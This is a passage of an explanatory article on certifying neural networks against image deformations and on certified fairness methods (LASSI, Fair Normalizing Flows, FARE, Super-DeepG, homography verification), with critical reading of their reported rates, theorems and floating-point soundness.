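The most striking gain is DeepPoly's rise from 6% to 77% on the first network, mostly for the same reason as in the toy example. Without a flow bound, the MILP had already certified 89% of the images, so at least 66 of DeepPoly's 77 percentage points come from images on which the network withstands all deformations with δ = 0.4, smooth or not. DeepPoly's advantage here is speed. With γ = 0.001, it took 12 seconds per image on average, against 48.6 seconds for the MILP without a flow bound, but its proofs covered only deformations within that flow bound.

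Ruoss and colleagues note that the higher rates apply only to sufficiently smooth deformations. At γ = 0.001 the restriction is severe. Opposite corners of an MNIST image are 54 steps apart, so no two displacements can differ by more than 0.054 pixels in either coordinate. The certificate therefore covers little more than shifts of the whole image by up to 0.4 pixels, which have only two parameters. The results for γ = 0.1 are more informative about real bending. At that setting, the MILP raises the CIFAR-10 ConvSmall network's rate from 38% to 46%, a much smaller gain than one would expect from the 69% at the smoothest setting.

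Certification quickly becomes harder as the allowed displacement grows. At δ = 0.5 without a flow bound, DeepPoly certified none of the images for the PGD-trained MNIST network, while the MILP certified 76%. The results also depend on how displacement is measured. For a DiffAI-trained ConvSmall network on MNIST at the same δ, the MILP certified 79% of images with the diamond, 74% with the disc and 50% with the square. The diamond lies inside the disc and the disc inside the square, so each successive shape allows more deformations.

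Each run of the MILP solver was limited to five minutes, which also affects the rates. At δ = 0.3, the MILP's certification rate for the PGD-trained network fell from 99% to 98% when γ went from 0.01 to 0.001. Every deformation allowed at 0.001 is also allowed at 0.01, so a complete search would certify at 0.001 every image certified at 0.01. The solver probably ran out of time on one image.

The largest network, with 108,000 neurons, was a CIFAR-10 ResNet, a design with shortcut connections between layers. At δ = 0.4, adding a flow bound of 0.1 raised DeepPoly's rate from 72% to 76% and its average time per image from 77 to 394 seconds. The MILP's rate rose from 87% to 89%, and its average time from 446 to 1,168 seconds.

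Rounding error could also make these certificates unsound, though this is a smaller concern. The ETH Zurich SRI Lab notes that ERAN's protection against rounding error doesn't extend to the linear and mixed-integer solver used in its refined modes. Enforcing the flow bound also requires linear programming, so these certificates probably lack that protection too.

### Certified does not mean correct

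The ResNet's accuracy is only 27.70%, a figure given in the appendix and not beside the certification rates. It therefore can't be both correct and certifiably robust on 89 images in 100. The certification rates for the CIFAR-10 ConvSmall network are also well above its accuracy of 42.60%. The rates for both networks must measure something other than the share of all images that are both correctly labelled and certified.

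The paper doesn't state the denominator of its published rates. According to the ETH Zurich SRI Lab's documentation, ERAN first checks whether the network classifies an image correctly, and for pixel noise it reports robust images as a share of the correctly classified ones. The documentation doesn't specify whether this also applies to vector fields. The base was probably not the correctly classified images among the 100. For the CIFAR-10 ConvSmall network there would be about 43 of these, so a single image would change the rate by over two points. But the published rates include both 31% and 32%, which requires a base of more than 50 images.

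The ResNet's 89% certification rate has two plausible readings. The 100 images may include ones the network misclassifies, with each certificate covering whatever label it predicts. This fits the paper's stated goal of proving that no deformation can change the predicted label. About 60 of the 89 certified images would then have a wrong label that no allowed deformation can correct. Alternatively, the network may have classified all 100 images correctly, in which case roughly 25% of all images (89% of 27.70%) would be both correct and certified. On either reading, the ResNet is far from a reliable classifier. This is much less of a problem for the MNIST networks, whose accuracies range from 94.52% to 97.53%.

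### Rotations and large photographs

Although a rotation is a special case of a vector field, Ruoss and colleagues advise using specialised methods such as DeepG when rotations are the only concern, because even a small rotation greatly displaces pixels near the edge of the image. Rotating an MNIST image by 10 degrees, for example, moves its corner pixels by about 2.5 pixels in one coordinate, while the main experiments stop at δ = 0.5.

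They also say that rotations need a large γ because of a singularity at the centre, but this seems to be a mistake. For a rotation by an angle θ of less than 90 degrees, the displacements of neighbouring pixels differ by at most sin θ in either coordinate, everywhere in the image. At 10 degrees this bound is 0.17, so the main obstacle is the size of the displacement. The two methods could also work together, since feeding the new pixel intervals into DeepG would cover images that are first deformed and then rotated.

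Ruoss and colleagues leave ImageNet out of their experiments because, they explain, normally trained ImageNet networks are not provably robust and adversarially trained ones have very low standard and certifiable accuracy. Computing the pixel intervals takes at most 0.02 seconds, even for an ImageNet image. Computing the planes for an ImageNet image takes 236 seconds on average, compared with 1.63 for MNIST and 5.03 for CIFAR-10, though parallel computation could reduce this. Ruoss and colleagues expect that any progress in robust training on ImageNet would "immediately" make such certificates possible. That is optimistic, because these times cover only describing the deformed images. The verifier still has to carry the bounds through the network, which already took minutes per image for the ResNet on 32-by-32-pixel photographs.

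## What do these certificates leave unproved, and what have later methods done about it?

Each of Ruoss's certificates covers one person or image and the variations that a formula can describe. No such formula exists for two photographs of similar faces, and a proof about one applicant doesn't show how a model treats whole groups or applicants nobody has checked. Later methods, two of which Ruoss co-authored, address these gaps, but each involves a trade-off.

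### Similar faces

LCIFR's similarity constraint compares columns such as race and income. Photographs have no such columns, and changing skin tone alters thousands of pixels in ways that limits on single pixels can't describe. LASSI replaces the constraint with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images.

The model, called Glow, consists of an encoder and a decoder that are exact inverses. The encoder turns a photograph into a list of numbers, its latent code, and the decoder turns the code back into the same photograph. To find a direction for pale skin, Peychev and colleagues take the average code of photographs labelled as showing pale skin and subtract the average code of the rest. Call the result a. If z is the code of a photograph, the similar people are those that the decoder produces from

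z + t·a, for t between −1 and 1.

These codes form a straight line segment, although the images they produce lie on a complicated curve.

The rest follows LCIFR but uses sampling instead of an exact solver. The producer trains a second network to map the points of the segment close together. To bound how close they end up, it adds random noise to t many times, runs the network on each result and finds the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs. The centre of this ball becomes the person's representation. This technique is called centre smoothing, and a theorem about it gives a distance d₁ within which, with high probability, the representations of all similar people lie. The consumer applies ordinary randomised smoothing to its classifier to get a radius d₂ within which the label stays the same. If d₁ is smaller than d₂, the person has a certificate. If the two steps can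 fail with probabilities α₁ and α₂, the certificate holds with probability at least 1 − α₁ − α₂.

Peychev and colleagues tested LASSI on 312 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. When the classifier detected smiles and only the pale skin attribute could vary, 0.6% of the photographs received certificates with ordinary training and 98.0% with LASSI. Accuracy fell only from 86.3% to 85.9%. When skin tone, age and blond hair could all vary, the certified share rose from 0.0% to 86.5%. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer explains the high rates on the German credit data, but not these. In a second task, detecting earrings, always giving the more common answer would be right for 78.2% of the photographs, while LASSI's accuracy ranged from 82.3% to 85.0%.

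The size of the gain depends on how one computes the direction a. Peychev and colleagues also tried the direction perpendicular to the boundary of a linear classifier that detects pale skin, with a different range for t. They could then certify 34.0% of the photographs with ordinary training, 90.3% by just adding generated similar faces to the training data, and 98.8% with LASSI.

Neither direction can be checked against real faces, because CelebA has no photographs of the same person with different skin colours. Peychev and colleagues therefore tested LASSI on computer-generated shapes, for which they had the true image at every orientation. LASSI certified 81.3% of the shapes. The label changed with the true orientation for 0.3% of all the shapes, and none of these had a certificate. That is encouraging, but faces are much harder to model than coloured blocks. The certificate covers only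 the variations that Glow generates, and Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that some faces a person would call similar may lie outside the segment and that Glow may be unable to produce others.

### What a group's data reveal

An LCIFR certificate covers only one consumer's classifier. Another consumer could use the same representations to guess applicants' race from correlated attributes and then discriminate. The usual defence is to train the encoder against an adversary, a network that tries to guess the sensitive attribute, but like defences tested only against known attacks, it can fail against new ones. On the Adult census data, adversaries of the kind used in training reached only 50.00% accuracy against one such method, no better than chance, but an adversary that first applied simple preprocessing reached 85.18%.

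*Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) bounds the accuracy of every possible adversary. The method encodes each of two groups with a separate normalising flow, an invertible network of the same family as Glow. Because each encoder is invertible, one can trace a representation back to the input that produced it and calculate how common that representation is in each group. The best possible adversary picks the group in which the representation is more common.

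Let Δ be the largest gap that any yes-or-no classifier could create between the shares of the two groups that receive a "yes". If both groups count equally, no adversary can then guess the group with accuracy above

(1 + Δ)/2.

Training reduces Δ while keeping the representations useful. On Adult, the bound was 61.12%, and a network trained to guess the attribute reached 59.56%. The bound implies that Δ is about 0.22, so no classifier built on these representations can approve the two groups at rates that differ by more than about 22 percentage points. Accuracy on the intended task was 84.43%, about 1.5 points lower than with the adversarially trained encoders.

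This calculation requires knowing how common each input is in each group. Balunović and colleagues estimate this from data, so their guarantee holds for the estimated population. They prove that a small error in the estimate can change Δ only slightly, but the size of the error is often impossible to compute.

In *FARE*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023) object that estimates of this kind have reliable error bounds only under restrictive assumptions, for example about how smoothly the data are distributed. Their encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people into a limited number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same representation. An adversary can't tell the people in a cell apart, so its best guess of someone's group depends only on the mix of groups in that cell, which can be estimated by counting. If 60 of 100 sampled people in a cell are women, the true share lies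 between about 50% and 70% with 95% confidence. FARE computes stricter intervals of this type for all the cells together and adds up the worst cases. The resulting bound holds with 95% confidence whatever the distribution, provided the data are a random sample of the people the model will serve.

For one representation of the Health data, FARE guaranteed that no classifier's approval rates would differ by more than 39.1 percentage points between age groups. The first classifier had a gap of 26.2 points. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 more, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had gaps below the bound.

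The tree discards detail, which lowered accuracy by up to 1.5 points in the main experiments. The bounds can also be weak on tasks the producer didn't plan for. In one case a classifier had a gap of at most 5 points, but the bound for its representation was 57 points, so another consumer's classifier might have been far less fair with the same data. Both methods also return to statistical parity, which has the weaknesses that Dwork and colleagues described.

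### Fairness for every possible applicant

LCIFR's certification rate describes the people in a test set, and each new applicant needs a new proof. Zhang and Sun call this local fairness and aim for a global guarantee instead. Write s for the sensitive attribute and x for everything else. Their requirement is

M(x, s) = M(x, s′) for every x, s and s′.

Already trained networks rarely pass such a check. Zhang and Sun cite Biswas and Rajan (2023), whose verifier found discrimination in 19 of 25 classifiers, reached no verdict on the other six and verified none as fair.

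The global requirement covers more people than LCIFR does, but it defines similarity more narrowly. LCIFR can also count people as similar if their incomes differ slightly. No useful model could treat every such pair alike, because small steps in income connect the poorest applicant to the richest, and all applicants who match in other respects would have to receive the same answer. Zhang and Sun avoid this by letting only s change, but then deleting the column s is enough to meet the requirement, even though other columns can still reveal s.

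Zhang and Sun start with a network whose random weights are close to zero and use Biswas and Rajan's verifier to prove that the network is globally fair. During training, they replace some people's sensitive attributes with random ones, choosing the probability of replacement so that the attribute's influence on the updates cancels out.

They compared their trained networks with LCIFR's on six datasets by changing each test person's sensitive attribute and checking whether the answer changed. Their networks' answers never changed. LCIFR's answers stayed the same for everyone on the census, German credit and Compas data, for 99.94% of people on bank marketing and for 99.10% on Health, but for only 51.10% on Law School, where LCIFR had also done badly in its original tests. Accuracy was similar, with the largest difference on Compas, where LCIFR reached 66.37% and the new method 67.75%. Training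 for 100 passes through the census data took 122 seconds with the new method and 497 seconds with LCIFR.

These are tests on particular people, so the global guarantee rests on the theory, which is weaker than the paper's summary of it. The main theorem concludes that after an update the network "is expected to be individually fair". A small invented example shows why that falls short of a proof. Suppose a network approves an applicant when

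b(x + as) > 0,

where b is positive and s is +1 or −1. It starts with a = 0, so s has no effect. The derivative of the score with respect to a is bs, which equals b for one group and −b for the other. These sum to zero, as the theory requires. Now suppose that a training batch records 33 people as +1 and 31 as −1, and that each person pushes equally hard for a higher score. The update moves a slightly above zero, and anyone whose x lies between −a and a now gets a different answer when s changes. Over all possible batches the average change in a is zero, but a real training run uses particular batches. Zhang and Sun limit the probability of large deviations by averaging over more samples, which makes the affected strip narrower without removing it.

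The supporting lemma has a second weakness. Its proof uses a linear approximation that is accurate for small updates, but the approximation errors could add up over thousands of steps.

Running the verifier on the trained networks could settle the matter, but Zhang and Sun report verification only for the six initial networks, because they think the theorem makes a later check unnecessary. Such a check might be inconclusive. The verifier needed 38.1 minutes to prove the initial census network fair on all 16,000 parts of the input space. On an ordinary trained classifier for the same task, it spent 178.1 minutes on just 21 parts, found discrimination in 15 and could not decide the other six.

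### Rotations and moving cameras

For images, recent work has mostly gone back to transformations with a few parameters, which suit particular uses better than moving every pixel freely. A 2021 paper by Lorenz, Ruoss and others takes the same approach to point clouds. A rotation acts directly on the coordinates of the points, so the proof doesn't have to deal with interpolation between pixels.

DeepG is precise but slow on flat images. It samples some angles, uses a linear solver to fit a line below each pixel's sampled values, and lowers the line by a safety margin to cover the angles in between. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) replace the solver with a formula. They prove that the best line touches at least one sampled value, so their tool, Super-DeepG, tries each value in turn. It also computes the margin in a single pass instead of by repeated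 splitting, which lets a graphics processor handle all the pixels at once.

For rotations of up to 30 degrees on MNIST, DeepG and Super-DeepG both certified 98% of the images. DeepG took 210.72 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.40, about 526 times faster. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. The 98% includes only correctly classified images, so it doesn't have the ambiguity of the vector field paper's rates.

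Super-DeepG handles such large rotations by dividing the range into one-degree intervals and proving each separately. That works for a single angle, but halving the range of every parameter of a vector field on an MNIST image would create 2^1568 cases. Super-DeepG's certificates allow larger movements, but they cover only rotation, scaling, shearing and translation.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and they want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Their method doesn't do this yet because it certifies classifiers, and a runway detector must also locate the runway in the image.

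Perspective also changes as a camera moves with an aircraft or car. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) handle this for flat objects such as traffic signs and runways in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*. An exact formula called a homography gives the new image position of each point on a flat surface. They bound the resulting pixel values with linear pieces and pass these bounds to a complete verifier. The formula generally fails for scenes with depth, where nearby objects shift against the background or hide it.

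They tested three rotations of up to 5 degrees and three shifts of up to one metre, each on 100 images per dataset. The table gives the percentage of images that the network classified correctly and the verifier certified.

| Camera movement | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | Traffic signs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Shift along x | 50 | 21 | 0 |
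| Shift along y | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Shift along z | 53 | 24 | 0 |

The zeros don't prove that every sign becomes unrecognisable when the camera moves, because the verifier ran out of time in 178 cases and the linear pieces also include some images that no camera movement produces. Still, the networks were already known to be fragile under simple pixel noise, and filling the empty borders with reflected image content instead of black didn't change the result.

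Durand and colleagues also examined a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. Its designers had not trained it for robustness. The verifier certified 16% of the test images for shifts of 10 centimetres and only 1% for rotations of one degree.

### Larger networks and rounded numbers

The networks in Ruoss's two papers had at most 108,000 neurons. The benchmarks of the 2026 verification competition, which Ladner and colleagues describe, include vision transformers and VGG-16, an image classifier whose standard form has about 138 million parameters. Each task concerns one stated property, usually for one input, so VGG-16's inclusion doesn't mean that a verifier can certify it for any set of variations. The time limits for all the tasks in a benchmark may total at most six hours. Verification also quickly becomes harder as networks and transformations grow more complex.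 In the camera experiments, it took 8 seconds on average for MNIST and 5,324 seconds for the traffic signs.

Rounding can invalidate a successful proof, and its effect depends on the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2^53 + 1 − 2^53. The exact answer is 1, but a computer using standard double precision and rounding down gets 0, because it can't represent 2^53 + 1. If it subtracts 2^53 before adding 1, it gets 1. Two machines that add the same numbers in different orders can give the same input different labels. A dishonest designer could build such a sum into a network to make the network behave differently on the machine than in the proof.

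The competition's organisers met this problem when deciding which answers were right. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 a counterexample must lie exactly within the input limits and must make the network fail when the organisers run it with a fixed version of the software. If the network fails only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since their reference run also rounds.

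A more direct solution is to verify the program that computes the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports how eight general software verifiers performed on 912 tasks of this kind. In its basic setting, the verifier ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones, but it ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC gave 371 correct verdicts and 121 wrong ones, all false alarms. PeSCo declared ten false properties true, which is a more dangerous mistake than a false alarm.
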